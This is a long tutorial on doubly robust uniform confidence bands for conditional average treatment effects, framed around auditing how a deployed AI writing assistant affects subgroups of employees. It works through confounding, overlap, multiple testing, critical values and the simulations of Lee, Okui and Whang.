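# Uniform confidence bands for the effects of a deployed AI system on subgroups of its users

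## What an audit of effects on user subgroups has to estimate

A deployment audit is a study of how an AI system affects the people it reaches once it is in use, as opposed to a test of its outputs before release. Some audits estimate only an average effect. Others estimate the effect on each kind of user to find out who gains and who loses, and these need margins of error that hold for every kind of user at once. A uniform confidence band provides this with a pair of curves around the estimated effects that encloses the true effects for all groups simultaneously with a stated probability, usually 95%. *Doubly Robust Uniform Confidence Band for the Conditional Average Treatment Effect Function* (Lee, Okui and Whang, 2016) proposes a band for data in which nobody randomised the treatment, as when users decide for themselves whether to take up a system.

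The average effect alone can be a poor guide to the effect on a subgroup. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviewed studies of software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. The time savings went mostly to physicians who had been slow at their notes, while efficient ones gained very little. A hospital that planned on the average would underestimate the savings for slow physicians and overestimate them for efficient ones.

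### One deployment, two outcomes per person

Suppose a company offers a writing assistant to its 20,000 employees and lets each of them choose whether to use it. The auditor picks an outcome, Y, such as the number of documents a person finishes in a month. Each employee has two potential outcomes for that month: Y1, the number they would finish with the assistant, and Y0, the number they would finish without it. The assistant's effect on that person is Y1 − Y0, so for someone who would finish 14 documents with it and 11 without it, the effect is 3 documents.

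Nobody can observe that 3. If D is 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, the records contain only Y = D·Y1 + (1 − D)·Y0, which is Y1 for a user and Y0 for a non-user. Comparing a person before and after adoption doesn't solve this problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) gives the example of a headache that goes away after an aspirin. It might have gone away anyway, and the same person on two occasions is two cases, each with one outcome missing.

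Under conditions given below, an audit can use data to estimate the average effect, E[Y1 − Y0], where E is the mean over the workforce. This average can be positive even when most people lose. If four employees in ten each gain 10 documents and the other six each lose one, the average effect is a gain of 3.4 documents.

The subgroup effect curve takes the same average separately for each kind of employee:

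g(x) = E[Y1 − Y0 | X = x]

Here X is the subgroup variable, such as years of service, and g(1) is the average effect among all employees with one year of service, whether or not they took up the assistant. The average of g over the workforce is the overall average effect, so a system that helps every group on average also helps the workforce on average.

The notation implicitly assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on whether others use the system, and that there is only one version of "using the system". Ding sets out both assumptions. Both can fail in an office. A non-user may receive cleaner drafts from a colleague who uses the assistant, and the vendor may change the underlying model halfway through the audit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists spillovers within teams and model updates during a study among the threats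 to AI trials, so randomisation alone doesn't remove them.

### Outcome gaps, accuracy gaps and effect gaps

Audits tend to run together three different quantities. An outcome gap is a difference between groups in how people fare, such as the number of documents they finish. An accuracy gap is a difference in how often the system's output is right. An effect gap is a difference in g(x), meaning in what the system changes for people. The invented company shows how a large outcome gap can exist with no effect gap at all:

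| Years of service | Documents a month without the assistant | Documents a month with the assistant | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Five or more | 16 | 18 | +2 |
| Gap between the groups | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The newer staff would be six documents behind even without the assistant, but an auditor who looks only at users sees that gap and may suspect that the assistant serves them badly.

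The outcome gap can have the opposite sign from the effect gap. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve and randomly allowed some of them an AI assistant. The more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated without the assistant, and 0.139 higher with it. An audit that compared only outcomes among users would make the less educated appear worse served, although the assistant raised their scores by 1.242 standard deviations and those of the more educated by only 0.834. In general, the outcome gap with the system equals the outcome gap without it plus the effect gap, which here is 0.548 − 0.408, or 0.139 up to rounding.

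Most fairness audits of AI measure gaps in accuracy, which are only loosely linked to effects. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as an illness. They showed that even the best possible predictor will generally score differently across groups that differ in health or circumstances, so equal accuracy is an unreliable measure of fairness. They argue that fairness depends on how outcomes change when somebody acts on the model in a particular setting. The same distinction seems to apply to a writing assistant. It could make more mistakes in the drafts of non-native speakers and still help them more than native speakers, because they had more to gain. It could also be equally accurate for two groups and hurt the one that never checks its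 suggestions.

### Why users and non-users are different people

With a randomised offer, an auditor could compare users and non-users more or less directly. Most deployments have no such lottery, and the people who take up an AI system are an unusual selection. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used face-to-face interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, of whom 12% used generative AI in their jobs. Among people in occupations well suited to AI, those with a degree, with more abstract work and with more say in workplace decisions were likelier to use it, and women were less likely to than men. Intensity varies too. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, a study from OpenAI and two universities, found that early-career workers send eight or nine more messages a week to ChatGPT Enterprise than the average active user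 in the same firm. (The study could not measure what share of early-career workers use it at all.)

Any of these traits may also affect the outcome, which would bias the plain comparison. If half of the 20,000 employees in the table have under five years of service, and 70% of these newer staff use the assistant but only 30% of the others do, users finish 13.8 documents on average and non-users 14.2. The assistant looks slightly harmful, although it adds two documents for everybody, because its users are mostly newer staff, who finish fewer documents anyway. A similar problem arose in a real comparison of kidney-stone treatments that Ding recounts. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%, yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Surgeons had used it more often on large stones, which are harder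 to treat.

People also choose based on what they expect to gain, and the resulting bias is harder to correct. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment has a harmful average effect of about −0.5. A "perfect doctor" treats exactly those patients whom the treatment will not hurt. The treated patients then average 2.2 points higher than the untreated, which makes the treatment look highly beneficial. When the doctor assigns treatment by coin flip instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

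No manager knows individual effects that well, but employees know something about their own. This knowledge affected an experiment by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It paid software developers to submit tasks and then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks with the largest expected gains were never randomised, so METR judged its estimate of the speed-up to be too low. Selection inflated the apparent effect in the doctor's case and probably shrank it here, so an auditor can't assume the direction of the bias when correcting for it.

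### Many covariates, few subgroup variables

The remedy is to compare users with non-users who resemble them in every relevant characteristic. These characteristics are the adjustment covariates, Z. For the writing assistant, Z might include perhaps dozens of variables, such as role, team, workload, first language, past output and experience with similar tools. The subgroup variables, X, are the one or two variables in Z by which the audit will report its results. Lee and colleagues limit X to one or two variables because a curve over three or more is hard to draw and the data quickly become sparse as variables are added.

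It is tempting to adjust only for X, since the report concerns only X. That fails whenever people with the same X still differ. Suppose half of the 10,000 newer employees write short notes and finish 14 documents a month without the assistant, while the other half write long reports and finish 6. The assistant again adds two for each. If 80% of the note-writers and 60% of the report-writers use it, users among the newer staff average about 12.6 documents and non-users about 8.7. The difference of 3.9 is nearly double the true effect, even though everyone in the comparison is new. Comparing note-writers with note-writers and report-writers with report-writers, then averaging, gives the correct 2. In symbols:

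g(x) = E[ E(Y | D = 1, Z) − E(Y | D = 0, Z) | X = x ]

The two inner terms are the expected outcomes of users and non-users with the same Z. An outcome model is a prediction of these terms.

This formula is correct only under unconfoundedness, the assumption that among people with the same Z, use of the system is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Two note-writers in the same team with the same workload may make different choices, but those choices must not depend on anything else related to their output, such as ambition or a private hunch about how much the assistant will help. The data can't confirm this assumption, because testing it would require the missing outcomes. Auditors have to argue for it from knowledge of how people came to use the system.

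The propensity score, π(z) = P(D = 1 | Z = z), is the probability that a person with covariates z uses the system. The formula also requires overlap, which means that this score is strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of person in the audit. If the legal department forbids the assistant, the department has no users, and no method can recover from the company's records what the assistant would do for its lawyers. Scores close to 0 or 1 are nearly as bad. Among 200 similar employees with a propensity score of 0.01, about two are users, so the estimate of how all 200 would do with the assistant depends on those two. Many estimators therefore need strict overlap, which means that every score is at least some fixed distance η from both 0 and 1.

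Adding covariates makes unconfoundedness more believable, but it also makes use of the system easier to predict, and overlap fails if use can be predicted perfectly. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that under strict overlap, no classifier can identify users from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier is right for 98% of employees, η can be at most 0.02. The paper also proves that under strict overlap, the average difference between users and non-users across the covariates must approach zero as covariates are added, unless the covariates are strongly correlated with one another. An auditor who assumes strict overlap with hundreds of loosely related covariates is therefore also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that users and non-users were already nearly alike on most of them.

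Lee and colleagues' method combines the propensity score and the outcome models into a doubly robust score for each person. Among people with a given x, these scores average to g(x) if either the propensity score or the outcome models are correct.

### What chance does to a search through groups

Even with perfect adjustment, estimates for groups vary by luck. Imagine that the assistant does nothing for anybody, and that the auditor tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The probability that all 20 tests stay quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The probability of at least one false finding is therefore

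1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

With five groups it is 23%, and with a hundred it is over 99%.

The best-known demonstration comes from ISIS-2, a trial that randomly assigned some 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks to a month of aspirin or a placebo. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, reports that 804 of 8,587 patients on aspirin died, against 1,016 of 8,600 on placebo, a difference far larger than chance would explain. Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis* reports that the editors of *The Lancet* wanted a table of results by subgroup, and the investigators agreed on condition that its first line compared astrological signs. They calculated the effect for each of the twelve signs and then pooled the two least promising, Libra and Gemini. Among patients born under those signs, 150 died on aspirin and 147 on placebo, so aspirin appeared useless. Among everyone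 else, 654 died on aspirin and 869 on placebo. Aspirin seemed to halve mortality among patients born under Capricorn.

Misleading subgroup results can arise with much less searching than pooling pairs of star signs, which allows 66 different pairs. The Oxford trial unit CTSU describes a hypothetical trial in which a treatment cuts deaths from 60 in 1,000 to 40 in 1,000. Split by even and odd birthdays, the deaths fall from 22 to 18 in one half and from 38 to 22 in the other, and a contrast at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. CTSU also reports that in an earlier heart-attack trial, ISIS-1, the drug atenolol looked especially good for patients born under Leo. When the investigators counted deaths over the first week rather than the first day or so, the only sign with a significant benefit was Scorpio.

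Peto argues that the overall result is often the best guide to the effect in every subgroup, unless investigators have a good prior reason to name one subgroup in advance and predict the direction of the difference. He adds that subgroup analyses are also too insensitive to detect many real differences. This advice is sound for aspirin trials, but it suits an audit less well when the purpose is to find users whom the system affects differently from the average, because the sponsor may not know in advance who they are.

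### Pointwise intervals, uniform bands and how to read them

A uniform band lets the auditor look everywhere and charges for it in width. Write L(x) and U(x) for the lower and upper limits at X = x. A 95% pointwise interval satisfies

P( L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) ) = 0.95 for each x taken singly,

and a 95% uniform band satisfies

P( L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in the range ) = 0.95.

The pointwise guarantee holds for an auditor who decided beforehand to examine employees with exactly three years of service, but not for one who draws the whole curve and then picks out the most alarming stretch. Pointwise intervals and uniform bands both extend a certain number of standard errors, called the critical value, on each side of the estimate. The critical value is 1.96 for a pointwise interval and was about 2.75 for the uniform band in the simulations of Lee and colleagues, which made the band about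 40% wider.

Suppose the audit of the writing assistant estimates an average effect of 2 documents a month and produces this band:

| Years of service | Estimated effect | 95% uniform band | Compared with zero | Compared with the average effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.7 to 5.5 | Gain | Larger |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | Gain | No clear difference |
| 15 | 0.5 | −0.8 to 1.8 | Undecided | Smaller |
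| 30 | −0.5 | −4.5 to 3.5 | Undecided | No clear difference |

The auditor can report a gain where the whole band lies above zero and a harm where it lies below zero. Comparing the band with the average effect tests whether the effect varies at all. Lee and colleagues reject a constant effect if the band excludes the estimated average at any point in the range. (They ignore the error in the average itself, which shrinks faster than the error in the curve as the sample grows.) Employees with 15 years of service, for example, gain less than average, but it is unclear whether they gain anything. A band that lies above zero for one group but not for another doesn't show that the two groups differ, though an auditor who compared the band only with zero might conclude that they do.

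The row for 30 years is the most open to misuse. Its band contains zero, which a company might present as evidence of no harm, but the band also includes a loss of four documents a month. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of accuracy audits for clinical risk models, likewise notes that when an audit finds no disparity, there may be none, the audit may have tested the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for a disparity to show.

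The band's protection applies only to the range of X for which the auditor built it. If someone draws separate 95% bands for twelve unrelated characteristics and publishes the most striking one, the risk of a false alarm is up to 46% if the assistant has no effect. The 95% also accounts only for chance. If the audit of the newer staff had left the kind of writing out of Z, more data would have narrowed the band around 3.9 documents, leaving the true effect of 2 outside it.

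## The band proposed by Lee, Okui and Whang, and its simulated tests

Lee and colleagues assume simple formulas for the models that use all the adjustment covariates in Z, because too few employees are alike in dozens of respects to estimate those models without a formula. They assume no formula for the subgroup effect curve, which depends on only a few variables, and estimate it with local averages. A formula for the curve could be wrong even if the models in Z were right. For example, if the assistant's effect rises in a straight line with workload, and workload peaks in mid-career, the effect by years of service has a hump that a straight line would miss.

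### One score for each person

The auditor starts by fitting three models. Two of them are outcome models, μ1(Z) for users and μ0(Z) for non-users, and in the simplest version each is a constant plus a weighted sum of the covariates. Least squares picks the weights in μ1 that minimise

Σ D_i · (Y_i − μ1(Z_i))²

where D_i restricts the sum to users. The weights in μ0 come from the same calculation among non-users. The remaining model is the propensity score, for which a common choice is a logit:

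π(Z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β0 + β1·Z1 + β2·Z2 + …)))

The coefficients of π maximise Σ [D_i · log π(Z_i) + (1 − D_i) · log(1 − π(Z_i))], which makes the observed take-up as probable as possible. Each employee then has three predictions, including one for the condition they did not choose.

The doubly robust score combines these predictions with the person's actual outcome:

ψ = μ1(Z) − μ0(Z) + D · (Y − μ1(Z)) / π(Z) − (1 − D) · (Y − μ0(Z)) / (1 − π(Z))

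The difference μ1 − μ0 is the effect that the outcome models predict. The other terms correct it by the model's prediction error for this person, divided by the probability of the choice the person made. Lee and colleagues write the terms in a different order. They credit the estimator to Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, who proposed it in 1994 as augmented inverse probability weighting.

Take an employee with a propensity score of 0.8 and predictions of 6 documents with the assistant and 5 without it. If this person uses the assistant and finishes 4 documents, the score is

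(6 − 5) + (4 − 6)/0.8 = −1.5

If the same person does not use it and finishes 7, the score is

(6 − 5) − (7 − 5)/0.2 = −9

The prediction is off by two documents in both cases, but the error moves the score by 2.5 for the user and by 10 for the non-user. Only one in five such employees is a non-user, so each non-user represents five people. Only averages of many scores are meaningful, so neither −1.5 nor −9 is a sensible estimate of an individual's effect.

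The score is therefore noisier when non-users are scarce. If outcomes vary around correct predictions with a standard deviation of s, the corrections give the score a standard deviation of s · √(1/π + 1/(1 − π)). When s is 4 documents, the score's standard deviation from the corrections is 8 documents if half of such employees use the assistant, 10 if 80% do, and about 40 if 99% do.

### Why one wrong model does no harm

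Suppose 80 of 100 employees like the one above use the assistant, so the correct propensity score is 0.8. If the outcome model predicts 10 documents for users, who actually average 6, their errors average −4, or −5 after division by 0.8. Averaged over all 100 employees, the correction is 80 × (−5)/100 = −4, which lowers the prediction from 10 to the correct 6. If instead the outcome model is right but the propensity score is wrong, at 0.5, users' errors average zero, and so does the correction.

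If either model is correct, the estimate is therefore consistent, meaning it approaches the truth as the sample grows. Unconfoundedness and overlap must hold in both cases.

If both are wrong, the errors multiply. Write π, μ1 and μ0 for the true quantities and p, m1 and m0 for what the fitted models would predict with unlimited data. The bias at X = x is then

E[ (p − π)/p · (m1 − μ1) + (p − π)/(1 − p) · (m0 − μ0) | X = x ]

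*Three Routes to One Answer* (2026), a tutorial on doubly robust estimators, gives this formula for the overall average effect, and the same algebra holds at each x. Each term is zero if either of its factors is zero. Small errors in both models also cause little bias. For example, if the propensity score is 10% too high and the outcome model for users is off by one document, the bias is about 0.1 documents.

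Large errors in both models can do more harm than a large error in just one. If 30% of some group use the assistant but the model estimates 10%, the factor (p − π)/p is −2, and an outcome model that overestimates by 4 documents makes the doubly robust estimate 8 too low. *Rescuing double robustness* (2025) calls this failure "double fragility". *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) had already argued that two wrong models are not necessarily better than one, and pointed out that a well-known simulation in favour of the method had kept the estimated propensities between 0.25 and 0.5.

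Analysts often guard against tiny propensity scores by raising every score below some floor, say 0.05, to that floor. *Three Routes to One Answer* notes that this makes a correct propensity model wrong wherever the true score lies below the floor. The estimate for those people then depends on the outcome models alone.

### From scores to a curve

A plot of the scores against years of service would look like a shapeless cloud, since a single score can be −9 when the effect is 1. Local linear regression finds the curve in the cloud. To estimate the effect at x, it fits a straight line to the scores of people near x, by choosing γ0 and γ1 to minimise

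Σ [ψ_i − γ0 − γ1 · (X_i − x)]² · K((X_i − x)/h)

The estimate ĝ(x) is γ0, the height of the line at x. The kernel K gives people near x more weight, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Lee and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, which gives someone one bandwidth away 61% of the weight of someone exactly at x, and someone three bandwidths away about 1%. The auditor repeats the fit at each x in the range.

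In large samples, errors in estimating the three models add almost nothing to the error in the curve, so the auditor can treat the fitted models as if they were known in advance. Because the models have fixed formulas, their errors shrink like 1/√n for n people. The curve's own error shrinks more slowly because the estimate at each x uses only the people near x.

The bandwidth is the hardest choice. A wide one averages over many people but flattens humps and fills in dips, which biases the estimate. A narrow one follows the curve but leaves more noise. Lee and colleagues begin with a standard rule by Ruppert, Sheather and Wand, which aims to minimise the total error:

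ĥ = [σ² · r / (3.54 · θ · n)]^(1/5)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores around the curve, r is the range of X, and θ is the average squared second derivative of the curve, which measures how sharply the curve bends. The bandwidth is wider when the scores are noisier and narrower when the curve bends more sharply.

This bandwidth works well for the estimate but not for the band. Because it balances bias against noise, the bias stays a fixed fraction of the standard error however large the sample becomes, and a margin of error that reflects only noise will be too small. If the bias is half a standard error, an interval of ±1.96 standard errors contains the truth about 92% of the time instead of 95%. Calonico, Cattaneo and Farrell (2015), in *On the Effect of Bias Estimation on Coverage Accuracy in Nonparametric Inference*, observe that most popular software nevertheless used such bandwidths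 for intervals by default.

Lee and colleagues respond with undersmoothing, which means choosing a bandwidth narrower than the one that minimises error:

h = ĥ · n^(1/5) · n^(−2/7)

The product of the two extra factors is n^(−3/35), which reduces the bandwidth to 59% of its original value for 500 people and 43% for 20,000. At 20,000, the bias falls to less than a fifth of what it was, because it is proportional to h², and the standard error rises by about half. The bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error as the sample grows, but slowly, since quadrupling the sample cuts the ratio of bias to standard error by only a quarter.

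Imai, Qin and Yanagi (2023), in *Doubly Robust Uniform Confidence Bands for Group-Time Conditional Average Treatment Effects*, extend the method to treatments that start at different times for different groups, but call the shrinkage factor ad hoc. Calonico and colleagues prove that an auditor can do at least as well by estimating the bias and subtracting it instead, if the standard error includes the noise in the bias estimate.

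Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, make a deeper objection. Any valid interval of this kind needs a limit on how sharply the true curve can bend, and that limit can't be determined from the data alone. Undersmoothing implicitly sets a limit for each sample size, but nobody has stated or defended it. They prefer to state the limit, keep the wider bandwidth and raise the critical value, in a common case from 1.96 to 2.18. Their objection also applies to a band, although neither 2.18 nor the proof about bias correction carries over directly, because their results and those of Calonico and colleagues concern a single point. If the assistant harms only people in their first three months, and the bandwidth is a year, the band may miss that harm while appearing precise.

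### The standard error at each point

The noise in ĝ(x) depends on how variable the scores are near x and how many people are there:

SE(x) = √( κ · σ²(x) / (n · h · f(x)) )

In this formula f(x) is the density of people at x, meaning the share of the sample per unit of X, and κ is the integral of K², which is 0.282 for the Gaussian kernel. The variance σ²(x) is a local average of squared residuals:

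σ²(x) = Σ (ψ_i − ĝ(X_i))² · K((X_i − x)/h) / ((n − k) · h · f(x))

where k is the number of coefficients in the three models.

Suppose an audit has 1,000 employees, a bandwidth of three years and scores with a standard deviation of 10. Around 1 year of service, where each year contains 3.7% of the staff, the standard error is about 0.50 documents. Around 30 years, where each year might contain 0.44%, it is about 1.46. Multiplying these by 2.75 gives margins of 1.4 and 4.0 documents, the same as in the invented audit above.

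### The critical value

The band takes the form

ĝ(x) − c · SE(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ ĝ(x) + c · SE(x), for every x from a to b

with the same critical value c at every point. It must be large enough that the biggest standardised error anywhere between a and b stays below it with the stated probability. Lee and colleagues compute it with two formulas, where 1 − α is the stated probability, such as 0.95, and log is the natural logarithm:

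a_n² = 2 · log((b − a)/h) + 2 · log(√λ / 6.283)

c = √( a_n² − 2 · log(log(1/√(1 − α))) )

The number 6.283 is 2π. The quantity λ describes how quickly the error curve wiggles. It depends only on the kernel and is 0.5 for the Gaussian kernel.

For a range ten bandwidths wide, the two parts of a_n² are 4.61 and −4.37, which sum to 0.24. For a 95% band, 1/√0.95 is 1.026, its logarithm is 0.0256, and the logarithm of that is −3.66, so the second term under the root contributes 7.33. The critical value is √7.56, or 2.75.

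The formula has an intuitive reading. The standardised error, plotted against x, is a wandering random curve. The expected number of times that such a curve climbs through the height c between a and b is

N(c) = ((b − a)/h) · (√λ / 6.283) · exp(−c²/2)

and it is equally likely to fall through −c. If such crossings are rare and nearly independent, the chance of having none at all is about exp(−2 · N(c)), and the critical value is the c that makes this 0.95. At 1.96 the same expression gives only 72%, so a pointwise interval drawn along the whole range would miss the true curve somewhere in more than a quarter of audits.

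The band also widens slowly as the range grows. The critical value is 2.75 for a range of ten bandwidths, 2.99 for twenty and 3.49 for a hundred. An auditor who extends the range from ten bandwidths to a hundred therefore gets a band 27% wider, if the standard errors stay the same.

Lee and colleagues' main theorem shows that this approximation becomes accurate reasonably fast as the sample grows. They first show that the standardised error at x is close to a weighted average of the errors in the scores near x. They then use a result by Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato to replace that average with a Gaussian random curve, and a formula by Piterbarg to get the distribution of the curve's highest point.

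An older approach uses the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of such a curve over an extremely long range. Its critical value is a_n + 3.66/a_n for a 95% band. With ten bandwidths a_n is only 0.49, and the result is 8.0, nearly three times as large as it needs to be. With a hundred bandwidths the two approaches give 3.87 and 3.49, so the Gumbel value does improve, but very slowly. (Lee and colleagues print a formula for the difference between the two critical values, [3.66/a_n]² in the 95% case. It is actually the difference between their squares.)

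The method needs no resampling, so the critical value can be computed on a pocket calculator. However, Imai and colleagues found in simulations of their own extension that bootstrap critical values generally gave better coverage. *DRCATE* (Lee, Okui and colleagues, 2020), a free module for the statistics program Stata, carries out the whole procedure with a logit or probit propensity score and linear outcome models.

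### Looking only for harm, and testing for a constant effect

Some audits ask only whether the system harms anyone. They can use a one-sided band, which puts a limit on g(x) from one direction and spends the entire 5% risk there. Only upward crossings or only downward crossings now matter, so the critical value becomes

c = √( a_n² − 2 · log(log(1/(1 − α))) )

For ten bandwidths and 95% confidence, the one-sided critical value is 2.49, about a tenth less than the two-sided value of 2.75. The auditor reports harm wherever the upper limit, ĝ(x) + 2.49 · SE(x), is below zero. If a group has an estimated effect of −1.3 documents and a standard error of 0.5, the one-sided upper limit is −0.06, so the auditor reports harm. The two-sided band would be inconclusive because its upper limit is 0.08.

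A company that wants to rule out harm needs the lower limit instead, ĝ(x) − 2.49 · SE(x). For the employees with 30 years of service in the invented audit, this limit is about −4.1, only slightly better for the company than the two-sided band's −4.5. The auditor has to choose the direction before seeing the estimates, because drawing both limits and reporting the more striking one carries up to a 10% risk of error.

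The test for a constant effect should compare the two-sided band with the average of g over the range from a to b, which may differ from the average effect for the whole workforce if the range leaves some people out. When the scores are equally noisy everywhere, ignoring the error in this average makes the test slightly cautious, because the curve and the average are computed from the same scores and partly err in the same direction.

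### Simulated tests

Lee and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, for which they knew the true curve. They generated 5,000 datasets for each setting, with 10 or 30 independent covariates and samples of 500 or 2,000 people. With 10 covariates, each following a standard normal distribution, the outcomes were

Y1 = 10 + (X1 + X2 + … + X10)/√10 + noise, and Y0 = 0

The probability of treatment was a logistic function of (X5 + … + X10)/√5. The subgroup variable was X1, so the true curve was the line g(x) = 10 + x/√10, and the band covered x from −1 to 1. To make a model wrong, Lee, Okui and Whang left out the second half of the covariates, X6 to X10, which all affect both treatment and outcome.

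The table gives the percentage of datasets in which the 95% band contained the entire true curve.

| Which models were right | 10 covariates, 500 people | 10 covariates, larger sample | 30 covariates, 500 people | 30 covariates, 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 93.9 | 94.1 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
| Only the propensity score | 88.1 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Only the outcome models | 92.6 | 92.9 | 95.2 | 93.5 |
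| Neither | 29.9 | 0.1 | 41.0 | 0.3 |

(The description of the simulations gives the larger sample as 2,000, but the coverage results for 10 covariates carry the label 3,000.)

With both models right, the band's coverage is close to the stated level. Coverage falls a little if the propensity score is wrong and rather more if the outcome models are wrong. A coverage of 88.1% means that the band misses the curve in 11.9% of audits, more than twice the stated 5%. Double robustness guarantees that the estimate converges to the truth, and the bias was close to zero in both cases, but it does not guarantee an accurate margin of error in a sample of 500. With only the propensity score right, the estimated standard error at the ends of the range was about 14% smaller than the actual spread of the estimates, which probably explains much of the shortfall. Lee and colleagues conclude that auditors should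 take particular care with the outcome models.

Lee and colleagues also compared the doubly robust estimate with two simpler ones. One uses only the propensity score, weighting each outcome by the inverse of the probability of the person's choice. The other uses only the outcome models. The next table shows the bias at the centre of the curve for 10 covariates and 500 people, with the standard deviation of the estimates in brackets.

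| Which models were right | Doubly robust | Propensity score only | Outcome models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.00 (0.18) | 0.03 (1.09) | 0.00 (0.11) |
| Only the propensity score | 0.00 (0.22) | 0.02 (1.03) | 0.29 (0.09) |
| Only the outcome models | 0.00 (0.15) | 0.30 (0.80) | 0.00 (0.11) |
| Neither | 0.30 (0.16) | 0.27 (0.83) | 0.29 (0.09) |

The estimate from the propensity score alone is about five times as noisy as the doubly robust one, because it divides whole outcomes, which are around 10, by the propensity score, while the doubly robust score divides only the prediction errors, which are around 1. Using the outcome models alone gives the most precise estimate when they are correct, but few auditors can be certain that they are.

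When both models were wrong, a larger sample made the band much worse. The bias comes from the missing covariates, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. At the centre of the curve, the bias was 0.295 with 500 people and 0.294 with 2,000, but the standard error fell from 0.146 to 0.076, so the band's margin shrank from about 0.40 to 0.21. With 500 people, a typical band still included the truth at the centre, though it often missed elsewhere. With 2,000, a typical band lay entirely above the truth. High coverage alone doesn't show that a method is good. With 500 people and both models wrong, the Gumbel band covered the curve 98.8% of the time only because it was so wide.

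A bias of 0.29 is small next to an effect of about 10, so an audit with this bias would still correctly conclude that everybody gains. It would be much less reliable for estimating how far a group's effect is from the overall average. It would also be much less reliable in a deployment where the true effects are near zero, because a bias of 0.29 could make a harm look like a gain.

The rows with one wrong model are also of limited use to an auditor who lacks some covariates. In those rows, X6 to X10 are recorded, and one model includes them while the other omits them. In a real audit, a trait that is absent from the records, such as ambition, is absent from both models. Double robustness protects only against a wrong formula for the covariates an auditor has, so the bottom row is the better guide to what happens when unconfoundedness fails.

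The simulated data also made the method's task easier in three ways. First, the true curve was a straight line, which local linear regression reproduces without smoothing bias at any bandwidth, so the simulations hardly tested the undersmoothing. Second, every untreated outcome was exactly zero, which the outcome model for the untreated fits perfectly even with half the covariates missing, so the large corrections for scarce non-users, like the one that produced the score of −9, never occurred. Third, about 95% of the propensity scores lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Increasing the covariates from 10 to 30 did not worsen overlap, because each covariate's influence on treatment shrank as more were added. D'Amour and colleagues' warning about overlap applies to deployments in which every added covariate makes use of the system easier to predict.

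The simulations also suggest how much variation a band of this kind can detect. At the ends of the range, the true effect differed from the average by 0.32. With 500 people and both models right, the band's margin there was about 0.54, so the test for a constant effect would usually have missed this difference. With 2,000 people the margin fell to 0.28, just below the difference.

### Where the method applies

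The theorem requires a continuous subgroup variable, with people at every value in the range and some beyond each end. Age and income fit. Years of service fit less well if the records contain only whole numbers, and job grade and first language don't fit at all. For a variable with a few distinct values, the auditor can average the doubly robust scores within each group, without smoothing, and adjust the intervals for the number of groups.

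The curve g must also be smooth, meaning that it has a continuous second derivative. Workplace rules can break this condition. If the company trains only employees who joined after a certain date, the effect may jump at that date, and local averaging will make the jump look like a slope. An auditor who knows of such a rule can draw a separate band on each side of the date, but the pair requires a larger critical value.

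Lee and colleagues also assume that people are independent of one another. Employees in one team share a manager, a workload and often a habit of using or avoiding the assistant, so 1,000 employees in 50 teams may contain much less information than the standard error formula implies. The band would then be too narrow even if all the models were right.

The number of subgroup variables, d, must be less than four. The bandwidth must shrink faster than n^(−1/(d + 4)) for the bias to vanish and more slowly than n^(−1/(2d)) for the Gaussian approximation to hold. With one variable, the exponent must lie between 1/5 and 1/2, a range that includes Lee and colleagues' choice of 2/7. With two variables, the limits are 1/6 and 1/4, so 2/7 is too large and the auditor needs a different rule. With four, both limits equal 1/8, so no exponent meets both conditions.

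Two subgroup variables also require a different critical value, and the published formula for it seems to contain an error. The formula approximates the probability that the band holds by an expression that includes the factor 1 + t/a_n², where t increases with the critical value. As printed, this factor multiplies the whole expression, which can then exceed 1 and so cannot be a probability. For a square of ten by ten bandwidths, the printed formula gives a critical value of about 2.6. This is less than the 2.75 for a single line of ten bandwidths, although the band must hold over a much larger region. Moving the factor inside the exponential, which seems right given the crossing argument, gives about 3.5. An audit that reports effects by age and prior skill together should use the larger value, or its band will be about a quarter too narrow.

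## Smoking and birth weight: one question, two samples and several estimators

Lee and colleagues used their band to study whether smoking in pregnancy reduces birth weight more for older mothers than for younger ones. Other researchers later applied their own estimators to the same question, so we can compare them here. The problem is structured like a deployment audit because nobody assigned the mothers to smoke, smokers differ from non-smokers in many ways, and the results concern a single characteristic, age. The outcome Y is the baby's weight in grams, D is 1 if the mother smoked, and g(x) is the average effect of smoking among mothers aged x.

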